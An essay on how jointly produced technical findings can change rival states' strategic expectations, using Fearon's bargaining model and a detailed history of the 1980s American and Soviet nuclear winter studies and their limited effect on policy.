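# Joint technical assessments between rival states, from nuclear winter and test verification to climate and AI

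## How a shared finding can change what rivals expect

A joint technical assessment is a statement of technical fact or probability that rival states helped to produce, or formally accepted, and that both can cite. Some early examples come from the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists studied how smoke from a nuclear war would affect the climate, and the two governments measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. Work on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change involved many more countries, and in the 2020s governments began to commission international reports on AI.

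One hope behind joint technical assessments is that they will change strategic expectations, meaning what a government believes about the results of conflict, competition or agreement, including what its rival will do. Justifying that hope requires explaining how a fact about smoke or rock could affect a negotiation.

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, defined an assessment as an organised attempt to gather knowledge and publish it in a form that decision makers can use. They left out advice that experts prepare for one government's private use. Between rivals the exclusion makes obvious sense, since neither can cite the other's secret estimate. But "joint" still covers very different arrangements, and four questions help to separate them:

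- Who produced the finding? Scientists from both countries may have written it together, or one side's scientists may have done the work while the other side's only read it. Some take part as representatives of their governments and others as individuals.
- Whose data did it use? If all the measurements came from one country's instruments, the other can always suspect a selection.
- Who approved it? A physicist's signature does not bind a foreign ministry.
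- What did it claim? The US National Academies distinguish assessments of natural processes and their causes from assessments of impacts and of possible responses, and point out that different people have interests at stake in each. How fast a wave travels through granite is an easier thing for rivals to agree on than what a treaty should permit.

### Why rivals miss deals that both would prefer

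Governments know that war is expensive before they start one, so why can't they agree in advance on roughly what it would decide, instead of fighting? *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gave this puzzle its standard form.

Suppose states A and B must divide a prize worth 1, such as a disputed territory. If they fight, A takes everything with probability p, and the war costs A c_A and B c_B, measured in the same units as the prize. Fighting is worth p − c_A to A, so A prefers any larger share to war. Fighting is worth 1 − p − c_B to B, so B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B, and these deals make up the bargaining range. When the two sides agree on p, the width of the range is the combined cost of the war, c_A + c_B, which is always more than zero. The result depends on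 three assumptions, none of which Fearon thought especially strong: there is one true probability of victory, neither government likes gambling for its own sake, and the states can split the prize finely or make up the difference with side payments.

The range can disappear when the two sides estimate p differently. Suppose conflict costs each side 0.05. A thinks it would win with probability 0.70, but B puts A's chance at 0.50. A will accept no less than 0.65 and B will offer no more than 0.55, so they fight over a prize they could have shared. The table shows this example under two possible joint findings, one about the odds and one about the costs.

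| Situation | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Cost to each | Least A accepts | Most B offers | Deals available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any finding | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.55 | None |
| Finding about the odds | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.55 to 0.63 |
| Finding about the costs | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.65 |

In the table, a deal exists only if the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the combined cost of conflict. At the start, the gap is 0.20 and the combined cost is 0.10, so there is no deal. The governments don't need to agree completely, since a deal exists in the second row even though their estimates still differ by 0.02. But a finding that narrowed the gap only to 0.12 would not produce a deal, even though both sides would have really changed their minds.

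This arithmetic applies even without a war. An unrestrained arms race is also a costly failure to agree, though what it means to "win" one is open to interpretation.

### Secrets, and what neither side knows

Fearon considered three explanations for how two sensible governments could hold estimates as far apart as 0.70 and 0.50. Leaders may believe their own patriotic rhetoric. Analysts may reason differently about a complicated world. Or each side may know something the other does not, and may have reason to misstate it. Fearon counted only the last of these, private information, as a fully rational explanation, because he followed the economist John Harsanyi in holding that rational people with the same evidence should reach the same probability.

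Fearon's main point is that bargaining gives governments reasons not to pool what they know, even though they could in principle do so and the pooled estimate would reveal a deal. A state gains by looking stronger or more determined than it is, and sometimes by hiding its strength. In his model, an announcement that B can make at no loss to itself leaves A's demand unchanged (unless A picks its demands at random), because B would make whichever announcement led to the smallest demand, whether or not it was true.

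His historical example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had good intelligence about Russian forces in Northeast Asia, and knew better than the Russians did how much its own army had improved. It could not use this knowledge in negotiations, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

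Joint technical work could reduce disbelief, since the sceptical side takes part in the measurement or checks it afterwards. It can do very little about secrets that lose their value when shared, so joint assessments probably can't cover much of what matters most in a war, including the plans for fighting it.

Shared uncertainty differs from secrecy because neither side knows the answer, so neither can settle the matter by disclosure. A government knows the yield of its own nuclear test, the energy the explosion released, but its rival has to estimate it unless the government discloses it or allows inspection. In 1982 neither superpower knew how far the smoke of burning cities would cool the planet, and finding out required research. Haas (1992) drew a similar distinction in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. In his account, governments facing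 complex problems want more than guesses about other people's intentions. They want experts to describe physical or social processes and the likely consequences of acting on them.

Under Fearon's strict definition of rationality, shared ignorance cannot by itself cause a disagreement, since two governments with the same thin evidence would arrive at the same estimate. Joint research on a common unknown must therefore change expectations in some other way. Governments may read the same evidence differently, which Fearon accepts as entirely plausible but classes as bounded rationality, and joint research may narrow those differences. Or it may move both governments' estimates together.

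A finding that shifts both rivals' estimates in the same direction does not necessarily help peace. Suppose both sides put A's chance of winning a war at 0.60, expect fighting to cost each of them 0.05 of what is in dispute, and have settled on a share of 0.60 for A. New research then persuades both that A's chance is only 0.45. Both sides now prefer a settlement to war only if A's share is between 0.40 and 0.50, so B would rather fight than keep the old settlement. A peaceful division still exists, but the two sides have to negotiate it.

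### Three routes from a finding to a bargain

The table already shows the first two routes. A finding may change beliefs about who would win, which narrows the gap between the estimates. It may also change beliefs about how costly failure would be, which makes the disagreement about winning matter less without reducing it. *Cost* is a broad term here, because Fearon measures it relative to what a state cares about in the dispute. It can also be a risk. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) models a confrontation in which either party can concede at any time, and the danger of a disaster that neither controls builds up while both hold out.

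When a finding raises one side's costs more than the other's, that side can have a motive to dispute it in public, even if its own scientists are convinced. In the example, raising only A's cost from 0.05 to 0.20 makes deals between 0.50 and 0.55 possible, but they all give A less than the 0.65 it used to insist on. A therefore has the same reason to dispute the finding as it has to exaggerate the strength of its army.

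The last way a shared finding can change expectations is by changing how likely governments think cheating is to be caught. Governments turn down deals they like when they expect the other side to break them. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, which arises because no authority above states can enforce the terms. Suppose a state could gain 0.10 by cheating on an arms limit unnoticed, but would lose 0.30 if the other side caught it and the agreement collapsed. It would expect to gain from cheating as long as the chance of detection was below 0.25. If joint measurements convince both governments that the chance is nearer 0.40 than 0.15, the limit becomes worth signing, even though neither has changed its mind about who would win a war or how much damage it would do. Verification, which means checking whether a party is keeping an agreement, depends on technical estimates of this kind. A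 finding can also make an agreement less attractive by persuading a government that it would miss violations it had expected to catch.

### Accepting the facts and still disagreeing

In the earlier case, both governments put A's chance of winning at 0.60 and each side's costs of fighting at 0.05. Both would then prefer any split that gives A between 0.55 and 0.65 to fighting, but A still wants 0.65 and B still wants A to get only 0.55. They know from the finding that a deal is possible, but they still have to agree on the split.

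Suppose both sides also accept that A's chance of winning rises to 0.68 if A strikes first and falls to 0.52 if B does. A will then hold its fire only if its share is more than 0.63, and B only if A's share is less than 0.57. No division satisfies both conditions, even though the two sides agree on every number. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often this large, and thought they more often do harm by narrowing the range of divisions both sides would accept and making other problems worse.

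He took preventive war more seriously, and it is the awkward case for anyone who expects shared knowledge to calm things down. A's chance of winning is p₁ today and will be p₂, a higher figure, from the next period on. A cannot bind itself not to use its future strength to demand more. If δ is the weight that governments give to each period relative to the one before, B does better to attack now whenever

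δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

With δ at 0.9, a cost to B of 0.05 and a starting chance for A of 0.40, an expected rise to 0.45 is already enough. The threshold is low because B pays for the war once and would live with the worse bargain in every later period. Here agreement about relative power, present and future, is part of the cause: B attacks because it believes the forecast. (Forecasts that change their own outcome are a separate difficulty.)

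Powell (2006) argued that information-based explanations of war also have limits, and that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems too. If that is right, many conflicts will remain even when rivals share better facts, unless those facts concern detection or enforcement.

Shared findings can also fail to produce peaceful cooperation. Haas cites international commodity agreements, where new knowledge led experts to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort to coordinate collapsed. He also notes many cases in which states reacted differently to the same expert evidence, such as when the United States and Britain assessed the cancer risk from the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin. When many countries share a problem, each may accept the science but leave the others to pay for acting on it.

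### Whose findings governments believe

The discussion so far has assumed that both governments receive the finding and believe it. Haas studied the experts who bring it to them. He defined an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values that motivate them to act, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project to which they apply their skills. When a crisis or a failed policy leaves governments unsure where their interests lie, they tend to call on such people. The experts gain lasting influence by taking up posts in advisory bodies and regulatory agencies, and one government's new view may then influence other governments. Haas thought the distribution of power still limits what experts can achieve.

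Nuclear arms control was one of the original cases in research on epistemic communities. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argued that an American epistemic community played a key role in the international development of arms control, and described that community as several factions with common ground against their rivals. The example shows that ideas can spread between adversaries without joint authorship, which is a reason to keep asking who produced a finding. Later research has been thinner than the concept's fame suggests. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complained that it had moved little beyond the 1992 volume and concentrated on groups of scientists and single cases.

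Haas's definition poses a further problem between rivals. A suspicious government that wants to dismiss a community's results will point to the shared values and common project that hold the community together. Clark and colleagues describe a long-standing view in international relations that governments distrust information from abroad because they assume other states produce it to gain an advantage. They add that states are more receptive when they see that their own welfare depends on what others do in a world they don't fully understand.

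A distrustful government may be more likely to listen to information that has three attributes, which Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) identified in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* after studying water management, farm research, fisheries and El Niño forecasts. Information has credibility when its users find it scientifically and technically adequate, salience when it bears on a choice they face at the time, and legitimacy when they regard the process behind it as fair and attentive to their concerns. Each audience makes these judgements for itself, so officials in Moscow can distrust a report that officials in Washington find credible.

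The same paper gives examples of failure. The parties to the biodiversity convention had little interest in the questions the Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed, and they largely ignored the assessment. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

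Cash and colleagues say that efforts fail when any one of the three attributes falls below some threshold, which they do not try to locate. The journal article that followed, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), says only that efforts are more likely to be effective when they strengthen all three together. Clark and colleagues call adequate levels of the three apparently necessary but not sufficient. The 2003 article's weaker claim seems safer, especially for arms control, which none of this work examined. Strengthening one attribute can also weaken another. Involving officials helps scientists ask useful questions and reassures governments about fairness, but it also makes the answers look political. A joint assessment between adversaries can hardly avoid this trade-off, because the participation that makes it acceptable to both sides also lets each bargain over the text.

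### Evidence that a finding mattered

It is easier to claim that an assessment had influence than to show it. Clark and colleagues first counted an assessment as influential only if it led governments or others to act differently than they otherwise would have. They then widened the definition to include changes in goals, beliefs and the agenda, since effects can be slow and indirect. Haas recommends tracing what experts did and when; comparing policy before, during and after their involvement; comparing countries where they were active with countries where they were not; and looking for other explanations of the same decisions.

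Together, these suggest a four-part test for every case from nuclear winter to AI. There should be evidence of what leaders believed before and after the finding. The finding should have reached decision makers before they acted. Other explanations, such as a change of leader, a budget crisis or a new technology, should not be enough to explain the action on their own. Finally, the government's negotiating position should visibly change, for example when it drops a demand, accepts an inspection or makes an offer it had earlier refused to make.

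Evidence about beliefs needs the most care. A government that has already decided on a policy will readily quote a report that supports it, so a speech citing the science is weak evidence that the science persuaded anyone. Private records made at the time are better evidence, as are concessions that required giving something up. Other explanations can be strong even when an assessment clearly gained influence. Clark and colleagues report that Stacy VanDeveer, who studied acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe, attributed their growing influence largely to changes in the political setting and much less to changes in the assessments.

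A single case will rarely settle whether shared findings change what rivals expect. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The same caution applies to explaining why a treaty followed a joint report, or why a negotiation failed despite one. If a finding narrowed the gap in the worked example from 0.20 to 0.12, the talks would still have broken down, so only the evidence about beliefs would reveal the change.

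## The nuclear winter studies, 1982 to 1986, and what became of their findings

Until the early 1980s, neither American nor Soviet leaders had a public scientific estimate of what smoke from a nuclear war would do to the climate. The Rand Corporation, an American research institute, had assessed the environmental effects of such a war in 1966, according to *Nuclear Winter Theory* (2019), but its study was classified. In the 1970s scientists worried mainly about damage to the ozone layer. Smoke became the main concern in 1982, and within about a year groups in both countries had calculated that it could cause severe cold, soon known as nuclear winter.

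### From burning cities to failed harvests

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion over a city can start fires kilometres away. The blast wave that follows puts out some of these fires and starts others in the wreckage. Where fuel is plentiful and the wind is light, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, a mass fire with a central column of hot air that draws in wind from every side. Soot, or black carbon, is the part of the smoke that matters most for the climate, because it absorbs sunlight strongly.

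The hot air carries the soot upwards. Rain removes particles from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, they can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the soot and can lift it further. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) describes this process as still poorly understood. Winds then spread the soot around the hemisphere. It absorbs incoming sunlight but lets much of the heat from the ground escape to space, so the land cools quickly and the oceans slowly. Rainfall also declines. Harvests could then fail even in countries that no bomb had hit.

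The darkness depends on the amount of soot. If fires put 150 million tonnes into the stratosphere, in line with Cold War studies of a large US–Soviet war, and winds spread it evenly over the 255 million square kilometres of the northern hemisphere, there would be about 0.59 grams above each square metre of ground. A round figure for how much light soot absorbs is 5 square metres per gram. Multiplying the two gives an optical depth, a measure of how strongly smoke or dust blocks light, of about 2.9. At that depth, about 5 percent of a direct beam (e^(−2.9)) would get through.

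| Soot (million tonnes) | Grams per square metre | Optical depth | Direct sunlight that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 75% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 38% |
| 150 | 0.59 | 2.9 | 5% |
| 300 | 1.18 | 5.9 | 0.3% |

The first 50 million tonnes of soot block more than 60 percent of the sunlight, whereas going from 150 to 300 million can block only the remaining 5 percent. A factor-of-two error in the soot estimate therefore matters a lot near the middle of the table. At 150 million tonnes it hardly changes the initial darkness, though the extra soot would take longer to clear. These figures assume that the sun is directly overhead. When it is 60 degrees from the vertical, its light passes through twice as much soot, and only about 0.3 percent gets through the 150-million-tonne layer. Real smoke would be patchy at first, and some scattered light would also reach the ground.

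### What the studies found

The Swedish environmental journal *Ambio* asked Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist in West Germany, to cover the atmosphere in a special issue on nuclear war. Martin (1988) recounts in *Nuclear winter* that Crutzen and John Birks of the University of Colorado first calculated how much ozone a war would destroy. They found no significant loss, because the superpowers had replaced many of their largest bombs with smaller warheads, which would lift less nitrogen oxide high into the stratosphere. They then made some quick calculations about fires. They estimated that if a million square kilometres of forest burned, along with cities, the smoke could block between 50 and 99 percent of sunlight. They did not calculate how far temperatures would fall.

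In December 1983, Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, published a study in *Science* of how nuclear war would affect the climate. They examined wars of between 100 and 10,000 megatons with a one-dimensional model, which calculates changes with height but leaves out geography and winds blowing from sea to land. In their baseline war of 5,000 megatons, fires produced 225 million tonnes of smoke. Land temperatures dropped to about −20 °C after a month and stayed below average for 300 days after the war.

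The 100-megaton case in TTAPS caused the most confusion. Many readers took it to mean that 100 bombs on 100 cities would be enough to cause a nuclear winter, but Martin points out that it involved 1,000 bombs and a vast number of burning cities. He thought any militarily realistic attack of that size would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling. TTAPS also suggested a sharp threshold for severe effects, which Sagan used to argue for deep cuts in arsenals. Later researchers rejected or qualified the idea. In the simple calculation above, light falls smoothly as soot increases.

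A companion paper by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and colleagues used the 10,000-megaton war as its reference case and applied the land temperatures to the whole globe. It raised the possibility of human extinction. Martin objected that Ehrlich and colleagues never explained how everyone would die, and offered Tasmania, with its southern ocean climate, hydroelectric power and many sheep, as a counterexample.

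Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre, published their results in the autumn of 1983, before TTAPS appeared in print. Theirs was the first three-dimensional simulation of nuclear winter, and it allowed ocean temperatures to change. *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (Goure, 1986) describes how coarse it was. Each grid box covered 12 degrees of latitude (more than 1,300 kilometres) and 15 degrees of longitude. The model had only two layers of air and ran on a computer with less memory than an IBM personal computer.

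Aleksandrov and Stenchikov assumed a 10,000-megaton war and found temperatures far below freezing across the northern hemisphere for up to a year. Part of that cooling came from a mistake in how the Soviet modellers used the optical depth from TTAPS. It counted both the light that particles absorb and the light they scatter, but the modellers treated all of it as absorption, which made the absorption about three times too strong. In 1985 Stenchikov and an East German colleague, P. Carl, cut the optical depth from 7 to 2.2 and got milder cooling. By the formula above, about 0.1 percent of direct sunlight gets through at a depth of 7, and 11 percent at 2.2.

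Two broader assessments also appeared in 1985. The US National Research Council judged severe cooling a real possibility but stressed how uncertain the estimates were. Scouras and colleagues cite its finding that intense fires tend to produce less smoke, but with more light-absorbing soot, which helps explain the uncertainty. SCOPE-ENUWAR came from an international scientific committee on environmental problems that held workshops in Leningrad, Paris and elsewhere. It gave much more attention to farming and ecosystems, and concluded that hunger could kill more people than the explosions.

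In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two American climate scientists who had taken part in the early work, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the likely result was milder than TTAPS had predicted. Their estimate became known as "nuclear autumn". They did not accept that it refuted the basic idea. Autumn temperatures in July would still ruin many crops. Scouras and colleagues report that improved models in the early 1990s still predicted average land cooling of 10 to 20 °C.

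### Why the estimates differed

The treatment of the oceans explains part of the difference. TTAPS found severe cooling over land and little over the sea. It acknowledged in the text that the oceans would moderate the cold, but emphasised the land results in its abstract and tables. Three-dimensional models could simulate sea air warming the continents. They could also represent rain and the movement of smoke in more detail. Critics had complained that early models removed too little smoke.

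Other differences came from the modellers' starting assumptions. Several early studies spread the smoke evenly from the ground up to 9 to 11 kilometres, which left much of it where rain could wash it out. Later ones usually placed it higher and let the sun lift it into the stratosphere. Studies also differed on which targets would burn and how much fuel they held, and some just assumed an amount of smoke. Scouras and colleagues found the studies hard to compare, both because of these differences and because they did not all report the same kinds of results.

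The two camps also disagreed about what the nuclear winter studies had to prove. Martin thought that TTAPS and Ehrlich's group wanted to show that the worst cases could happen, while their critics wanted to know the most likely outcome and expected proponents to demonstrate it with high confidence. So some of the argument could have continued even if everyone had accepted the same model. Most of the critics Martin discussed had not built models of their own.

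### How joint the research was

Soviet and American scientists had plenty of contact. Aleksandrov had the TTAPS material by April 1983. That autumn, a television link connected scientists in Washington and Moscow during the conference that publicised the findings. The two sides held a technical exchange in Moscow in August 1984 and a working group meeting in January 1985. Sagan thanked Soviet colleagues for organising "independent confirmation" of a climatic catastrophe. The Soviet physicist Sergei Kapitsa told a forum in Washington that the findings were credible because different groups agreed.

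Goure (1985), in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*, rejected the claim that the Soviet findings were independent. Leon Goure, an American analyst under contract to the US Defense Nuclear Agency, relied on published sources and conversations with Soviet scientists. He found that the Soviet scientists had taken their war scenarios and soot figures from Crutzen and Birks and from TTAPS. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's atmospheric model also came from an American design of 1971. Two groups that put similar smoke into their models should get similar cooling, so in Goure's view the agreement confirmed very little.

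Goure, a Pentagon contractor studying Soviet propaganda, was not a neutral judge. His first report said Soviet scientists had contributed "very little, if at all". His second, a year later, was somewhat more generous and credited them with the first three-dimensional simulation. But there was other evidence for his complaint about data. Sagan had asked Soviet scientists for particle sizes from their old atmospheric nuclear tests, measurements of smoke from large fires, and the war scenarios they considered likely, but they did not supply them. Turco, TTAPS's lead author, wrote in September 1984 that the Soviet side had provided no substantial physical data since the Washington conference.

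The missing scenarios show that the two sides shared only some of the uncertainty about nuclear winter. Nobody knew how the atmosphere would respond to the smoke, but the amount of smoke depended on each side's targets, which it kept secret. Goure thought this secrecy explained why Soviet scientists used Western scenarios in public. The American scenarios were not real war plans either, and Martin noted that TTAPS gave no detailed strategic rationale for any of them.

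Goure also accused Aleksandrov and Stenchikov of choosing the worst case. Aleksandrov replied that 10,000 megatons had been the basic case in an early TTAPS draft. Michael MacCracken, an American climate modeller, gave Martin an account that supports this. According to MacCracken, TTAPS later halved the size of the baseline war and corrected a factor-of-two error in smoke density, and the two changes cancelled out.

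On the evidence, the Soviet work was only a partial check on the American results, because running borrowed smoke estimates through another model tests the predicted atmospheric effects but not the estimates themselves. The absorption error weakened the atmospheric test too until 1985. Goure's harsher conclusion, that the Soviet effort was mainly propaganda, goes further than this evidence requires, although he had other grounds for it. Soviet writers kept citing the 1983 results after Stenchikov and Carl had published milder ones.

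Other accounts put more weight on the common effort. *Nuclear Winter Theory* agrees with Goure that Soviet scientists adopted the idea from America, but it describes researchers around the world working on the problem with the best models and computers they had. Some Russian writers treat the American and Soviet papers of 1983 to 1985 as one body of work. Stenchikov's later career also suggests that the research was more than a propaganda exercise. In 2007 he and the American climate scientists Alan Robock and Luke Oman published a new study of a superpower war.

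SCOPE-ENUWAR came closest to a joint technical assessment, because scientists from both blocs contributed to a common report. But the Soviet contributions, according to Goure, relied on the uncorrected 1983 results, and neither superpower had to approve the report's conclusions.

### What scientists still dispute

In a 2007 study, Robock, Oman and Stenchikov used a modern climate model to simulate the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot. The average global temperature fell by 7 to 8 °C, and rain and snowfall dropped by 45 percent, for years. The temperature figure includes the oceans, so it is not directly comparable with the −20 °C that TTAPS reported for land. *Nuclear Winter Theory* states that newer models have confirmed most of the main findings of the 1980s. But the 2007 study began with soot already in the atmosphere, so it did not test how much soot would get there, which is the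 subject of the sharpest recent disagreement.

Several groups have modeled the climate effects of the same imagined war between India and Pakistan. Michael Mills and colleagues estimated that it would cool the globe by about 1.1 °C in the first year and 1.6 °C after five years. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, used the same war and climate model as Mills's group but also simulated the fires. They found only modest effects and no nuclear winter. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the simulated fire was not typical of the mass fires that would follow attacks on dense cities. The groups disagree mainly about how much fuel the cities contain and whether firestorms would form. Researchers at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, later found more cooling than the Los Alamos group had, but it did not last as long as Mills's group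 had estimated.

The US Congress asked for a new review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its committee set out four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one nuclear detonation. It ran no models and did not estimate the climate effects of each scenario, and radioactive fallout was outside its remit. The committee concluded that uncertainty accumulates from each step to the next, and that it is relatively large for fires and their emissions and for the effects on society. It recommended that modelling groups run the same cases and compare the results, as climate scientists already do.

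The committee also noted that many older studies modeled wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than today's stockpiles would allow. That is a good reason to redo the calculations, but it does not show that a war today would be harmless to the climate. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, funded the review, as it had the Los Alamos and Livermore studies.

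An international assessment is also under way. The UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) created a panel of 21 scientists to examine the physical and social effects of nuclear war, including fallout, over periods from days to decades. The panel can review existing work and commission new modelling. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December 2024 by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. Russia, France and the United Kingdom voted against it, and China voted in favour. The United States did not vote. It had abstained at the committee stage, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UN Committee Advances Study of Nuclear War Effects Without US Support* (2024) reported.

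The panel first met in September 2025. The following month its chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, told diplomats that it had formed three working groups, on the physical effects of explosions, direct harm to people and ecosystems, and wider economic and political effects (Cetto, *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, 2025). The panel consulted governments, experts and others at UN headquarters in April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). In November Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) listed the panel among current efforts to update the science. The General Assembly is due to consider the final report in 2027. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, and the resolution does not require any government to accept their findings.

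## Whether nuclear winter changed American or Soviet policy

The nuclear winter findings became public in October 1983, and within months Sagan's *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* used them to argue for scrapping more than 90 percent of the world's strategic nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration accepted that the risk might be real but kept its existing plans. Soviet spokesmen called the catastrophe certain, while their government kept opposing deep cuts in its own missiles. It is much harder to establish whether the science influenced anyone in power. The main evidence that it did comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985 to 1991 and spoke about the science's influence nine years after he left office.

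### Sagan's case for deep cuts

Sagan published his argument in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. It has three steps:

1. A nuclear war wrecks the climate once it passes a rough threshold, somewhere around 500 to 2,000 warheads.
2. A first strike big enough to disarm a superpower would pass that threshold, so the attacker would ruin itself even if the victim never fired back.
3. The world's arsenals should therefore fall below the threshold.

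Sagan hedged the first step heavily. He put it at a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 high-yield bursts on the ground at places such as missile silos. In the CIA's intelligence assessment *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), American analysts objected that a count of warheads is the wrong measure. The climate responds to the mass of smoke, which also depends on the weather, the season and how well the targets burn. The analysts expected the damage to worsen gradually, with no threshold number of warheads.

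Sagan could have given up the threshold and kept much of his argument, because he thought the uncertainty was a reason to stay below the lowest plausible figure. But if damage rises gradually, the science supports only the general claim that fewer weapons are safer, and negotiators can't use it to justify stopping at 1,000 warheads rather than 5,000.

For the second step he counted targets. The United States had about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and each also had dozens of bomber bases, command posts and submarine ports. At two or three warheads per target, a convincing first strike would take between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads. That is well above 500, but most of them would hit silos, and Sagan's threshold for attacks on silos started at 2,000. The smallest such strike would only just reach it. Sagan could reply that few leaders would accept even a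 moderate chance of starving their own country. But an attacker could choose to strike in winter, and the CIA's analysts mentioned research that found relatively minor cooling after a winter war.

Sagan recognised that governments could also change their weapons. A one-kiloton warhead that burrowed two or three metres into the ground before exploding would dig a crater about 60 metres across. With enough accuracy it could destroy a hardened silo, and several thousand such warheads might not cause a nuclear winter. Sagan disliked the idea because they would be perfect first-strike weapons, and because each side would keep its older warheads, which would produce more smoke, during a long changeover. He also saw little hope in a treaty against aiming at cities, because a missile's crew could change its target back an hour after inspectors had read the coordinates.

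J.J. Gertler, an analyst at Rand, saw nuclear winter as a problem for NATO, which relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion with conventional forces. If a large nuclear attack is suicidal, so is a large nuclear reply. *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023) describes Gertler's worry that Moscow might invade on the assumption that Washington would be too frightened of nuclear winter to respond. So if a large nuclear attack is suicidal, a nuclear first strike becomes less tempting, but a conventional war could become more so.

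The third step would have meant destroying 94 percent of the roughly 18,000 strategic warheads of 1983, leaving 1,000. Sagan pointed out that both superpowers had regarded arsenals of about that size as an adequate deterrent in the 1950s and 1960s, but he admitted that the reductions would be dangerous, because at some point a first strike small enough to spare the climate could destroy almost all the remaining silos. Both sides would need retaliatory forces that could survive such an attack, and he suggested that each might help the other to build them. Britain, France and China would eventually have to disarm as well. He also foresaw that a smaller nuclear power might build up to the threshold so that the great powers would take it seriously.

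### The Pentagon keeps its plans

American officials had early warnings from their own experts. A 1983 study at Livermore found that a full-scale nuclear war could cool the continents by up to 30 °C, according to a National Security Archive update republished by Portside (2024). In a chart for a February 1984 briefing, the Defense Nuclear Agency described the effect of the smoke as "atmospheric trauma" (National Security Archive, 2022).

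On 11 February 1985, Reagan himself brought up nuclear winter by name and said that many reputable scientists expected a nuclear war to end in victory for no one. Retro Report, a documentary producer, later used these remarks in a film. The same day, he said there was no question that the United States was militarily weaker than the Soviet Union, according to the transcript at the Reagan Library (1985). He evidently saw no conflict between thinking that nobody could win a nuclear war and worrying about which side was ahead.

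Congress had ordered the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to report on the policy implications by March. Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, accepted that a major war might lower temperatures, at least across the northern mid-latitudes, but said nobody could predict by how much or for how long. His scientific advisers thought the evidence ruled out neither months of frost nor a complete absence of long-term effects. He concluded that deterrence, arms control and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles in flight, remained "fundamentally sound".

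The nuclear winter findings came too late to have prompted the policies Weinberger was defending. He wrote that those policies had begun before anyone was investigating the climate effects. Reagan had announced his missile defence plan in March 1983, seven months before the findings became public.

Sagan's own threshold did, however, support Weinberger's doubt that any cuts achievable in the near term would make a large war much less destructive. The administration had proposed that each side cut its ballistic missile warheads to 5,000, which would leave 10,000 between them, five times the top of Sagan's range. Weinberger also thought that even a single layer of missile defence might help the climate more than such cuts.

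Sagan had already answered the second point. The most optimistic informed estimates he knew of had 5 to 30 percent of attacking missiles getting through. Five percent of 18,000 warheads is 900, which is within his threshold range. He also expected the other side to respond to any defence by building more missiles.

Cities would burn in a nuclear war even if, as Weinberger claimed, American strategy did not target civilians. Sagan noted that nuclear doctrine called for attacks on industry that supports a war, and that such industry is nearly always in or near a city.

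Malhotra and Jaworek quote the White House science adviser, George Keyworth, who called the report "mostly mush", and Congress demanded a fuller one. In September 1985 a study prepared for the Pentagon, which did not represent official policy, raised questions about what nuclear winter meant for strategy, targeting and civil defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. The Pentagon's revised report of March 1986 again emphasised the uncertainty and defended existing policy. NATO stopped funding work on the effects of nuclear war, according to research by Simone Turchetti that Malhotra and Jaworek cite.

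Malhotra and Jaworek, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, knew of no evident effect of the nuclear winter finding on American plans for using nuclear weapons, then or since. Much of the relevant evidence is secret, so they could have missed something. But nothing in the public record suggests that the finding led Washington to drop a demand or make a new offer. Officials still had the issue in mind in 1988, when an interagency study predicted that a nuclear war would severely disrupt food production and distribution.

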